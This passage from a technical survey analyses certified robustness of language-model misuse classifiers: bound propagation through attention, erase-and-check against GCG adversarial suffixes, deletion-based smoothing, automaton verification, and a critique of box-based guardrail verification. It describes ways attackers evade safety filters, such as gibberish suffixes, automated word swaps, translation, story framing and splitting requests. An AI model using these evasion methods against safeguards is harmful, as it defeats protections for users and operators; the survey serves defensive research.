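Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all the entries of $M$ to the training error, which makes the network less sensitive. They apply the method to convolutional networks, bidirectional LSTMs, and S4, a model that updates an internal state with each word. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a second-order term that limits how quickly the slopes change, but only for the convolutional networks and LSTMs.

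The 2025 paper claims 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, and the 2026 paper claims 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted into ten topics. Both figures match entries in the papers' own tables for accuracy under one attack, PSO, and neither is the share of texts proved robust. The inequality certifies a given text if its right-hand side is smaller than the margin, but the main results do not include how often this happens. Huang and colleagues' experiment with typing errors showed that accuracy under attack can be almost three times the true robust accuracy.

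The 90.7% also counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's accuracy on unedited questions was 63.3%, so it still classified about 57% of all questions correctly after the attack. Bouri and colleagues compare their 90.7% with the 2025 method's 67.3%, which Bouri and Saoud appear to have measured on a random sample that included misclassified texts. If both methods were measured over all questions, the newer one probably did worse on this test.

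### Bounds through attention

Most of these networks have only a few layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) describes an attempt to use interval bounds on BERT, but the bounds were too loose to give any certificate because BERT is so deep.

Depth is only part of the difficulty, because a single attention layer already loses a lot. The layer compares one token's query vector $q$ with every token's key vector $k_j$, turns the resulting scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors $v_j$:

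$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}(s), \qquad y = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $m$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose a token's query and key are the same vector of 64 numbers, each between −1 and 1. Its score with itself is a sum of squares divided by 8, so it lies between 0 and 8. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives −8 to 8. The softmax then exponentiates the score, which makes the lower limit on that token's term about 3,000 times too small.

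The averaging step loses more precision. If two tokens have scores that each lie between −1 and 1 and values of exactly 1, the output is always 1 because the weights add up to 1. But interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, between 0.12 and 0.88. It therefore bounds the output between 0.24 and 1.76, which the next layer takes as its input range.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi et al., 2020) replaced the intervals with linear bounds like those of CROWN, and certified Transformers of up to three layers against changes to the vectors of one or two words. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert et al., 2021) introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes and the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. DeepT handled up to 12 layers, with average certified radii up to 28 times those of earlier methods. It also certified sentences in which every word could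 change to a synonym. However, the networks were much narrower than BERT, and both groups simplified the normalisation step. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that neither method covers inserted or deleted words.

### The exact worst case for one attention head

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) examines how far the bounds of Transformer verifiers lie from the true worst case. A Transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. Ataei analyzes one head at a time and finds how far its output can move in a chosen direction.

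Ataei shows that the problem is hard because query and key can both vary in their product, not because of the softmax. Finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a head that reads only two tokens, if the tokens range over boxes. Once their score can vary by between 1.12 and 2, no fast algorithm can always estimate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range unless P = NP, so better bounding rules cannot make a fast verifier tight on every head.

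Lists of synonyms are easier than boxes. Let $h_j$ be the value of token $j$ in the chosen direction. The head's output exceeds a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} > \lambda, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0$$

Once the word that supplies the query is fixed, each term of the last sum depends on the word at only one position. A solver can therefore choose the best substitute at each position separately and raise $\lambda$ until the total reaches zero. It repeats this for each possible query word and keeps the highest result. For 20 words with nine choices each, the solver computes about 1,600 candidate scores instead of checking $9^{20}$ sentences.

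In a full Transformer, this shortcut works only in the first layer. From the second layer on, each token's vector depends on every word in the sentence, so its possible values no longer form a short list. For continuous regions, Ataei computes an upper bound by conic programming, an extension of linear programming that can represent exponentials. When the radius is small, the error of this bound shrinks at about the square of the radius.

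Ataei tested the bound on every head of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers. It was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN for every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each test changed one head's input vectors and bounded only that head's output, so none certified a whole model's output. With 13 tokens, the median calculation for one head took 382 seconds, or about 15 hours for all 144 heads.

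### Certified models and deployed ones

| Work | Largest network | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Small convolutional network or LSTM | Listed synonyms for every word |
| Huang and colleagues | Shallow convolutional network | A few synonyms or typing errors |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | One convolutional layer | One or two character edits |
| Shi and colleagues | Three-layer Transformer | Vector changes at one or two words |
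| Bonaert and colleagues | Narrow 12-layer Transformer | Vector changes, or synonyms for every word |
| Ataei | One head of GPT-2 small | Vector changes at the head's input |

The convolutional layer that LipsLev certifies has at most 150,000 weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, so even the smaller one is more than 100,000 times as large. Anthropic's production probe is far smaller than either model, but a synonym certificate for it would also have to cover Claude's layers.

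Abad Rocamora and colleagues name two further obstacles to certifying Transformers against character edits. A tokenizer groups characters before the model reads them, so certification would also require a bound on how much one edit can change the tokens. Standard attention also has no finite value for $G$, because its output can change arbitrarily fast when the input vectors are large.

### When the user can rephrase

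An attacker whose request fails can reword it in ways that are not on the defender's list. Bouri and Saoud call it unrealistic to assume that attackers will keep to the list, and Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude paraphrases from their specification. Translating the request, putting it in a story or spreading it over two messages all produce texts outside $B(x)$. A larger and faster verifier would not change this, because the edit set itself excludes those texts.

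A synonym certificate is also local, so it protects only texts chosen in advance. A newly written request will rarely differ from a known harmful prompt only by synonym substitutions.

Certificates of this kind are most useful against someone who takes a published prompt that the filter already blocks and uses a program to swap words until the filter passes it. Ordinary classifiers can be very weak against such programs, as the fall from 89% to 7.9% in Jia and colleagues' experiment shows. A certificate for the published prompt would guarantee that no combination of the listed substitutions could get it past the filter, however long the program ran.

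That protection might still come with too many false positives. Training against the bound lowered the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' classifier on unedited reviews by 8 percentage points, and they do not report how much of the loss came from false positives. Anthropic's production system refuses 0.05% of queries. If certified training raised its false positive rate by one percentage point, it would refuse about 20 times as many.

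## Guarantees from deleting, sampling or enumerating tokens

Each layer of a network loosens the bounds that pass through it, so certificates for word and character edits exist only for small models. An alternative is to run the classifier on many texts and reason only from the labels it assigns. The simplest guarantee of this kind holds for a classifier of any size.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a defence against attacks that add text to a harmful request. One such attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that defeats a model's safeguards when appended to the request. Erase-and-check uses an existing filter and flags a prompt if the filter flags the prompt itself or any version of it with up to $d$ tokens erased.

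Let $h(P)$ be 1 if the filter flags prompt $P$ and 0 if it does not, and let $E_d(Q)$ contain the prompt $Q$ and all its erased versions. The procedure computes

$$\mathrm{EC}(Q) = \max_{Q' \in E_d(Q)} h(Q')$$

Suppose an attacker turns a harmful request $P$ into $Q$ by adding at most $d$ tokens. Erasing exactly those tokens gives back $P$, so $P$ is one of the versions in $E_d(Q)$, and

$$\mathrm{EC}(Q) \ge h(P)$$

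Therefore, if the filter flags the original request, erase-and-check flags the altered one. This guarantee holds regardless of how the filter works, even if the attacker knows all its weights.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the numbers of calls to the filter are:

| Additions covered | Versions to check | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | The last 1, 2, …, 20 tokens erased | 21 |
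| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | Every such block erased | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens anywhere | Every set of up to 3 tokens erased | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 tokens anywhere | Every set of up to 20 tokens erased | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

The third figure is $1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700$, for erasing no tokens, one, two or three.

Covering additions at the end can take even less computation. If a decoder-only classifier scores a text from the vector of its last token, a single run gives the scores of all the shortened versions, because later tokens do not affect earlier vectors. Erase-and-check then flags the prompt if the score passes the threshold at any of the last $d + 1$ positions. Anthropic's output classifier works similarly, cutting an answer off at the first flagged token.

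### Why false positives rise

Erase-and-check accepts a harmless prompt only if the filter judges every version of it harmless. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of texts and its errors were independent, erase-and-check would block about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 filter calls per prompt, 84% with 1,811 and practically all of them with 166,751. The actual rates are lower because versions of the same prompt are nearly identical, so the filter's errors on them are correlated.

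A more accurate filter would not remove all these false positives, because the guarantee itself causes some of them, as with monotone classifiers. A procedure that flags "How do I blow up a building" and whose guarantee covers three added words must also flag "How do I blow up a photo of a building". Unlike with monotone classifiers, $d$ limits the problem here.

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. One was the language model Llama 2, prompted to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller model, which they trained on harmful and safe prompts. They also trained it on safe prompts with some tokens erased, so that it would learn to classify these fragments as safe.

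Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 of those kept for testing. These are also the certified accuracies of erase-and-check, for every value of $d$. Measuring them required no attacks, because erase-and-check is guaranteed to be at least as accurate on the attacked requests as the classifier is on the originals.

Erasing tokens adds substantial protection, since without it GCG needed only 12 added tokens to reduce DistilBERT's detection rate from 100% to zero. A variant that saves computation by checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of GCG prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but it has no guarantee.

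False positives were rare in these tests. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. DistilBERT also passed 98.3% when the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens from anywhere. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster in that setting, and the researchers tested it only up to 12 tokens. With up to six tokens erased anywhere, DistilBERT wrongly flagged one of 120 safe prompts, but checking each prompt took 28 seconds. The safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens, and the same check on a 100-token prompt would take about 1.3 billion classifier calls.

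These false-positive rates probably understate the rates on real traffic, because few of the safe prompts resemble a harmful request. ChatGPT wrote them about subjects such as Marie Curie and Halloween. Even on these prompts, 98.3% accuracy means two false alarms in 120, or 1.7%, while Anthropic's production system refuses 0.05% of queries.

The guarantee also covers only additions. If the attacker replaces a word of the request, erasing tokens cannot restore it. Erase-and-check still works if the filter flags the request without that word, but the operator would have to test this separately.

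### Majority votes over random deletions

Randomised smoothing covers replaced and deleted words too. It makes many random changes to a text, runs the classifier on each result and takes a majority vote. The random change is usually Gaussian noise for images or for vectors inside a language model, but for text it can be deleting words. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this deletion method and tested it on malware. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text with any number of classes.

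CERT-ED deletes each word independently with probability $p$ and passes what is left to the base classifier $f$. The score of class $y$ is the share of deletions that lead to that verdict:

$$p_y(x) = \Pr\big[f(\text{what is left of } x) = y\big]$$

The smoothed classifier chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all $r$ of them, and the edited text then leaves the same words as the original would. Votes can change only in the remaining cases, so no score can move by more than $1 - p^r$. In the worst case the leading class loses that much and the runner-up gains it. If $\mu_1$ is a lower limit on the leading score and $\mu_2$ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the verdict survives as long as

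$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 \ge 2(1 - p^r)$$

Solving for $r$ gives the certified radius, the number of edits that provably cannot change the verdict:

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p\!\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that this radius also holds for insertions and deletions. With $p = 0.9$ and scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the radius is 5.

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ possible deletions, so CERT-ED estimates the scores from a random sample of 4,000 and computes statistical limits around them. The certificate therefore has a confidence level, here 95%, which means that for each text there is at most a 5% chance that the sample produces a radius that is too large. If the limits are correct, no choice of $r$ edits changes the smoothed verdict, so the 5% is not an attacker's chance of success.

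The table gives results for RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, after fine-tuning on texts with deleted words. The last column follows from the formula when all the votes agree.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
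| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (email) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

The spam result is the most encouraging for misuse detection. Smoothing lowered accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, and at least half of the emails had the largest certified radius that the deletion rate allows. RoBERTa is also far larger than the networks that researchers have certified with bounds.

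When CERT-ED deletes 90% of a 228-word spam email, about 23 words remain, which is often enough to recognise spam. A 14-word harmful request keeps only one or two words on average, and none 23% of the time. If the classifier passes an empty text, as it should, the radius for that request cannot exceed 3, even if the classifier flags every other fragment, including single words such as "how". Deleting fewer words does not help, because the largest possible radius is zero at any deletion rate below 50%.

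In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) let the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, because longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and stay recognisable. They report that the median number of texts a certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That is equivalent to only roughly five more edits, since on the spam data a CERT-ED radius of 6 covers at least $10^{38}$ texts, or more than six orders of magnitude per edit.

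An operator can also change the voting rule. *RS-Del* has adjustable decision thresholds, which make one class more robust but increase errors on the other. If a filter with $p = 0.9$ flags a text when at least 20% of the votes are for "harmful", a request with 95% of the votes for "harmful" stays flagged after up to 13 edits instead of 5. The lower threshold also produces more false positives, because a harmless text passes only if fewer than 20% of its fragments look harmful.

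Erase-and-check is the extreme case, in which one vote is enough to flag a prompt as harmful. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a smoothing procedure that checks the same shortened prompts but requires a majority. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the majority rule can certify suffixes of at most 10 tokens, half the length that erase-and-check can certify.

### CluCERT and an incomplete proof

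Random deletion leaves broken sentences. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use synonyms instead, and apply smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5 without access to its weights. The method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and CluCERT keeps only the most important ones.
2. CluCERT makes 1,000 variants by masking random words and filling the gaps with similar words, mostly from WordNet, a database of word meanings.
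3. It groups the variants by their sentence vectors and discards all but the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 classifies the remaining variants, and the vote shares determine a certified radius at 95% confidence.

The table gives the average radius, measured in replaced words, alongside results for two earlier smoothing methods that Wang and colleagues ran on the same shortened inputs.

| Method | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) | GSM8K (maths problems) |
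|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

These radii are estimates rather than guarantees. If the variants keep $s$ of $n$ words and the attacker replaces $d$, the certificate requires

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\gamma\left(1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the limits on the two highest vote shares. The bracket is the probability that a variant keeps at least one replaced word, and $\gamma$ is the highest probability, over all texts and edits, that such a variant changes the verdict. The safe choice is $\gamma = 1$. Wang and colleagues instead set $\gamma$ to about $p_1$, under an independence assumption that an attacker has every reason to break. This helps uncertain verdicts most. With a vote share of 0.6, it makes the requirement 40% weaker.

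The proof also assumes that two texts produce the same variant whenever they agree on all the words the variant keeps. WordNet synonyms depend on the word they replace, so this assumption appears to fail at the positions the attacker has changed. The radius counts changes to the shortened input, so it does not cover an edit that alters which words the language model keeps. The paper's abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but its experiments cover only reviews, news and maths problems.

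### Specifications that are sets of strings

The guarantees so far concern edits to a given text. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a global specification, a set of strings described by a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, updating its state after each, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. A small automaton can describe an infinite set, such as all texts that do not contain the word "anthrax".

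For a misuse classifier, let $N$ be the set of texts that it passes and $A$ the set of texts that a rule permits it to pass. The specification is

$$N \subseteq A$$

A solver cannot check this directly, because there is no simple description of $N$. The method therefore learns an automaton $H$ that imitates the network, using Angluin's L\* algorithm, which builds an automaton from yes-or-no answers about individual strings. It then works in a loop:

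1. L\* queries the network and proposes an automaton $H$.
2. A model checker, a program that compares automata exactly, decides whether $H$ accepts any string outside $A$.
3. If it does, the method runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the string is a real counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise L\* uses the string to correct $H$.
4. If $H$ stays inside $A$, the method draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and $H$ rejects. Any such string goes back to L\*. If there is none, the method reports that the property holds.

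The last step makes the guarantee "probably approximately correct". With confidence $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is now the allowed chance of error, a random string violates the specification with probability less than $\varepsilon$. If the network and $H$ disagreed on a random string with probability $\varepsilon$ or more, the chance of finding no disagreement in $m$ random strings would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ to 0.0005, which requires about 16,600 strings for the first check and more for later ones.

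They trained 30 recurrent networks to imitate random automata with up to 30 states and an alphabet of five letters, and checked 138 specifications. The method found violations of 109 specifications in an average of 21 seconds, while random testing found violations of 122 but took 92 seconds. The learned automata made the errors easier to understand because the counterexamples averaged 11 letters instead of 111. In 81 cases, the automaton also revealed a loop that an attacker could repeat to produce more failures.

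The main weakness of this method for text is its use of random strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues choose each letter independently, and strings of randomly chosen tokens are almost always gibberish. Meaningful prompts make up far less than 0.05% of such strings, so a classifier could let through every harmful request in English and still meet the guarantee. Sampling real traffic would fix this, but would give an ordinary estimate of the error rate, which holds only while users behave as before.

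Vocabulary size is another obstacle, because an automaton needs a transition from every state for every symbol. The learned automata averaged 26 states, which means 130 transitions with five letters and 1.3 million with 50,000 tokens. The loop may also never end, because a network can accept a set of strings that no finite automaton describes. And if an operator can write the rule as an automaton, they can enforce it with certainty by running that automaton beside the classifier and blocking everything outside $A$.

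### Accuracy over every possible input

If the vocabulary is small enough and the texts are short enough, a model can be tested on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied Transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy. The researchers also looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work internally.

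Each model has a single attention layer, which attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one and copies what it attends to. Attention produces a weighted average, so if the largest number beats each smaller number separately, it also beats a mixture of them. A proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Shorter proofs bound parts of the model separately and assume the worst about how the parts combine. Some also replace matrices with simpler ones. The table gives averages over 151 trained models.

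| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | $3.4 \times 10^{7}$ | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, with the matrices unsimplified | $2.1 \times 10^{6}$ | 70.2% |

The middle proof takes about four million times less computation than the exhaustive one and loses fewer than five percentage points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to judge explanations of a model, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

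Unlike most specifications for classifiers, this one concerns an average. A bound of 95.31% allows about 787,000 wrong answers and does not identify them, so it would give little assurance to an operator whose attackers search for exactly those inputs. For longer texts, an average over all token sequences would again mostly measure performance on gibberish.

The method is also hard to extend to larger models. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case combination of the small errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. The models have no feed-forward or normalisation layers, and Gross and colleagues expect such errors to be a problem in deeper networks. There is also no definition of "harmful" that a program can apply to every input, as there is for the largest of four numbers.

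### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Certainty | What the classifier must already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Up to $d$ added tokens | Certain | Flag the original request |
| Smoothing by deletion | Up to $r$ edited words | 95% confidence for each text | Flag most random fragments of the request |
| Learned automaton | All but a small share of random strings | $1 - \gamma$ confidence | Behave enough like a small automaton for the search to end |
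| Accuracy proof | The average over all inputs | Certain | Compute its answer in a way that people understand |

Erase-and-check requires the least of the classifier on harmful requests, which explains its high certified accuracy. It requires more on harmless requests, because the classifier must pass every shortened version of them. Smoothing is more demanding on harmful requests, because the classifier must detect them from fragments that a person might not recognise as harmful.

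None of these methods shows that a classifier recognises harmful requests. With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check has no guarantee for the 8% of AdvBench requests that Llama 2 passes even without an attack. DistilBERT's 100% was measured on 120 requests from the same collection as its training examples. If an attacker translates a request or hides it in a story and the filter passes the new version, that version becomes the "original request" $P$ in the proof, and the guarantee doesn't cover it because $h(P) = 0$.

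## Verifying only the last layer of a guardrail classifier

Erase-and-check and smoothing both rely on the classifier recognising harmful texts, and in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins and colleagues tried to verify that it does. They defined regions around the vectors of 10,000 harmful texts and asked whether a misuse classifier (which they call a guardrail classifier) flags every point inside. Bounds through a large Transformer are too loose to determine this, so they verified only the classification head.

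### Three classifiers and a collection of toxic texts

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a publicly available safety dataset for language models, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three have the head described in the first section, $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the final-layer vector of the first token for BERT and of the last token for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

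The harmful texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, much of it implicit. The study therefore concerns toxicity, and its results don't directly apply to requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Kezins and colleagues set two thresholds for each classifier, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen texts. The "optimal" threshold maximises the share of harmful texts caught minus the share of harmless texts flagged. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful texts, so the classifier misses none of them.

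They then described the harmful region in three ways. The first is a single box around all 10,000 vectors, with rotated axes as in ANTONIO, which shares an author with this paper. The second is a set of smaller boxes, one around each dense group of vectors that the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN finds. The third is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the vectors.

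### The worst corner of a box

For a linear head, one calculation decides whether a whole box lies above the threshold, as it did for the toy classifier in the first section. The lowest score occurs where the sum inside the sigmoid is lowest:

$$z(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

In a box, each $x_i$ can take any value from $l_i$ to $u_i$, whatever the other coordinates are. The terms can therefore be minimised one at a time. If $w_i$ is positive, the term $w_ix_i$ is lowest at $x_i = l_i$, and if $w_i$ is negative, it is lowest at $x_i = u_i$. Adding up the lowest terms gives

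$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \min(w_il_i,\ w_iu_i)$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min}) > \tau$, the classifier flags every point in the box and the answer is UNSAT. If not, the corner that gives $z_{\min}$ is a point in the box that the classifier does not flag, so the answer is SAT. The method is therefore sound and complete. Although a box in 4,096 dimensions has $2^{4096}$ corners, finding the one that gives $z_{\min}$ takes only 4,096 small steps.

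Take $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, and let $x_1$ lie between 0.6 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.4. The first weight is positive, so the worst $x_1$ is 0.6. The second is negative, so the worst $x_2$ is 0.4. This gives

$$z_{\min} = 2(0.6) - 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.3, \qquad \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$$

The calculation proves that the classifier flags every point in the box when the threshold is 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.6 makes this false, because the classifier no longer flags the corner (0.6, 0.4).

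### A probability from a Gaussian mixture

The Gaussian version gives a percentage in place of a yes or no. Suppose the harmful vectors follow a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is again Gaussian, so $z$ has mean $m = w \cdot \mu + b$ and variance $s^2 = w^\top \Sigma w$. The threshold on the score becomes a threshold on $z$, and the probability of a flag is

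$$P(f(x) > \tau) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

If $m = 1.2$, $s = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.6$, the threshold on $z$ is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. That is 1.59 standard deviations below the mean, so about 94% of the distribution lies above it. For a mixture, the flag probability is the weighted average of the components' flag probabilities. If a second component had $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.5$, its flag probability would be 34%. With weights of 0.8 on the first component and 0.2 on the second, the total would be about 82%.

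Kezins and colleagues call this total a probabilistic certificate. It is exact for the fitted distribution, but its accuracy for real texts depends on how well that distribution fits them.

### Every box failed

The table gives the results. The numbers of harmless texts flagged follow from the precision and recall that Kezins and colleagues report.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
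| Area under the ROC curve | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful texts caught, of 100 | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Harmless texts flagged, of 100 | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Harmless texts flagged there, of 100 | 59 | 83 | 3 |
| Single box, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Several boxes, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
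| Gaussian coverage, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Gaussian coverage, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers offers a deterministic guarantee over harmful content, and that red-teaming cannot replace verification. The first conclusion is correct for these classifiers. Supporting the second would require a result that testing could not have produced, and the last row of the table suggests there was none.

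### For a linear head, a proof over the hull is a test of the points

Consider the tightest convex region that could be drawn around the harmful vectors, their convex hull. Kezins and colleagues do not discuss it, but a short derivation shows what verifying it would involve. Call the vectors $p_1, \dots, p_N$. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of them, $x = \sum_i \lambda_i p_i$, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Because $z$ is linear,

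$$z(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, z(p_i) \ \ge\ \min_i z(p_i)$$

The lowest score in the hull is therefore the lowest score of any of the original texts, so the classifier flags every point of the hull exactly when it flags all $N$ texts. Testing the classifier on 10,000 texts is enough to verify it on the infinitely many vectors between them. Casadio and colleagues rejected convex hulls because constructing them takes too much computation, but this method doesn't require constructing the hull.

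A box can give a different answer from the hull only because it includes points outside the hull. Suppose the box in the worked example came from three texts with the vectors (0.6, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0.4). Their values of $z$ are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1, so the lowest score is $\sigma(0.6)$, or about 0.65. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier flags all three texts and every point in their hull. The box still fails verification at the corner (0.6, 0.4), which combines the first coordinate of one text with the second coordinate of another.

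The solver returns SAT for a box if the classifier misses one of the texts used to build it, which a test would have found. It also returns SAT if the classifier flags all of those texts but fails elsewhere in the box, at a point that may not correspond to any text.

In the experiment, the first explanation was enough to account for the single-box results. The single box contains all 10,000 vectors by construction, and the lowest scores among those texts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below even the pessimistic thresholds. The check on each model's single box was therefore bound to return SAT, regardless of the box's corners. The same explanation is probably enough for the smaller boxes, but HDBSCAN can leave isolated vectors outside every group, and the lowest-scoring texts may have been among them.

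Kezins and colleagues also use the same low scores to answer the objection that the counterexamples might not correspond to any real text. They say the SAT results are "not mere artifacts of geometric over-approximation", because known harmful texts inside the boxes already score below the threshold. They are right that the classifier misses these texts, but ordinary scoring found those misses, and a developer could find such texts by sorting the 10,000 scores. The two examples printed in the paper are lists of stereotypes, about women and about Chinese people, each followed by a rambling continuation from a language model.

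The paper does not report how many of the 10,000 texts fell below each threshold. That number would be more useful than the SAT answers, because a box fails whether it contains one such text or 4,000. A more informative experiment would remove those texts, redraw the boxes and test whether the new boxes could be proved.

### Why the corner of a large box is almost always low

They probably could not, for a reason that has little to do with the classifier's quality. Suppose that $d$ coordinates contribute equally and independently to $z$, each with a normal distribution. Among 10,000 texts, the lowest contribution from a given coordinate is typically about 3.85 standard deviations below its average. The worst corner combines all $d$ of these minimums, so its distance below the average $z$ grows with $d$. In real texts, high and low contributions partly cancel, so the standard deviation of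 $z$ grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. The corner is therefore about $3.85\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations of $z$ below the average text.

The standard small versions of BERT and GPT-2 use vectors with 768 coordinates. At that length, the corner would be more than 100 standard deviations below the average. The real figure is smaller because a trained head relies on some directions much more than others. But even if only ten coordinates mattered, the corner would be about 12 standard deviations below the average, while the worst of the 10,000 texts would be about 3.85 below. A classifier could therefore flag every harmful text comfortably and still fail the box test.

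Boxes in many dimensions also exclude harmful texts that they should contain. Kezins and colleagues measured this by building boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and testing them on 100 others. A single box contained 83% of the new texts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama, and dividing Llama's box into smaller ones raised that to 28% at best. They attribute the low figure to Llama's representations of harm being spread over a wide area.

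The number of dimensions explains much of the difference between the two models. In any one dimension, a new text from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the box by having a new lowest or highest value. If the dimensions were independent, the text would have about an 86% chance of staying inside the box in all 768 of GPT-2's dimensions, close to the measured 83%. For Llama's 4,096 dimensions the chance would be 44%, compared with the measured 23%. Part of that gap may come from the rotation, which fits the axes to the texts that define the box and so makes the box tighter around those texts than around new ones.

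Harmless texts also fall inside the boxes. GPT-2's single box had a precision of 56%. Under the usual definition of precision, that means about 65 of the 100 harmless test texts were in the box. Under the definition in the paper's text (the share of harmless texts kept out), the number would be 44. Either way, the specification requires GPT-2 to flag dozens of harmless texts. A SAT result for that box is therefore partly a sign that the classifier is working properly, and UNSAT would have been worrying because it would mean GPT-2 flags all of those harmless texts.

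The overlap arises because the region is built from vectors inside the classifier being checked. When GPT-2 represents a harmful text much like a harmless one, the box extends to include the harmful text and also takes in harmless texts nearby. Each classifier therefore has its own specification, which changes when the classifier is retrained. Casadio and colleagues instead drew their boxes in the output of a frozen encoder, so every classifier they trained on that output was checked against the same specification.

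### Reading the Gaussian percentages

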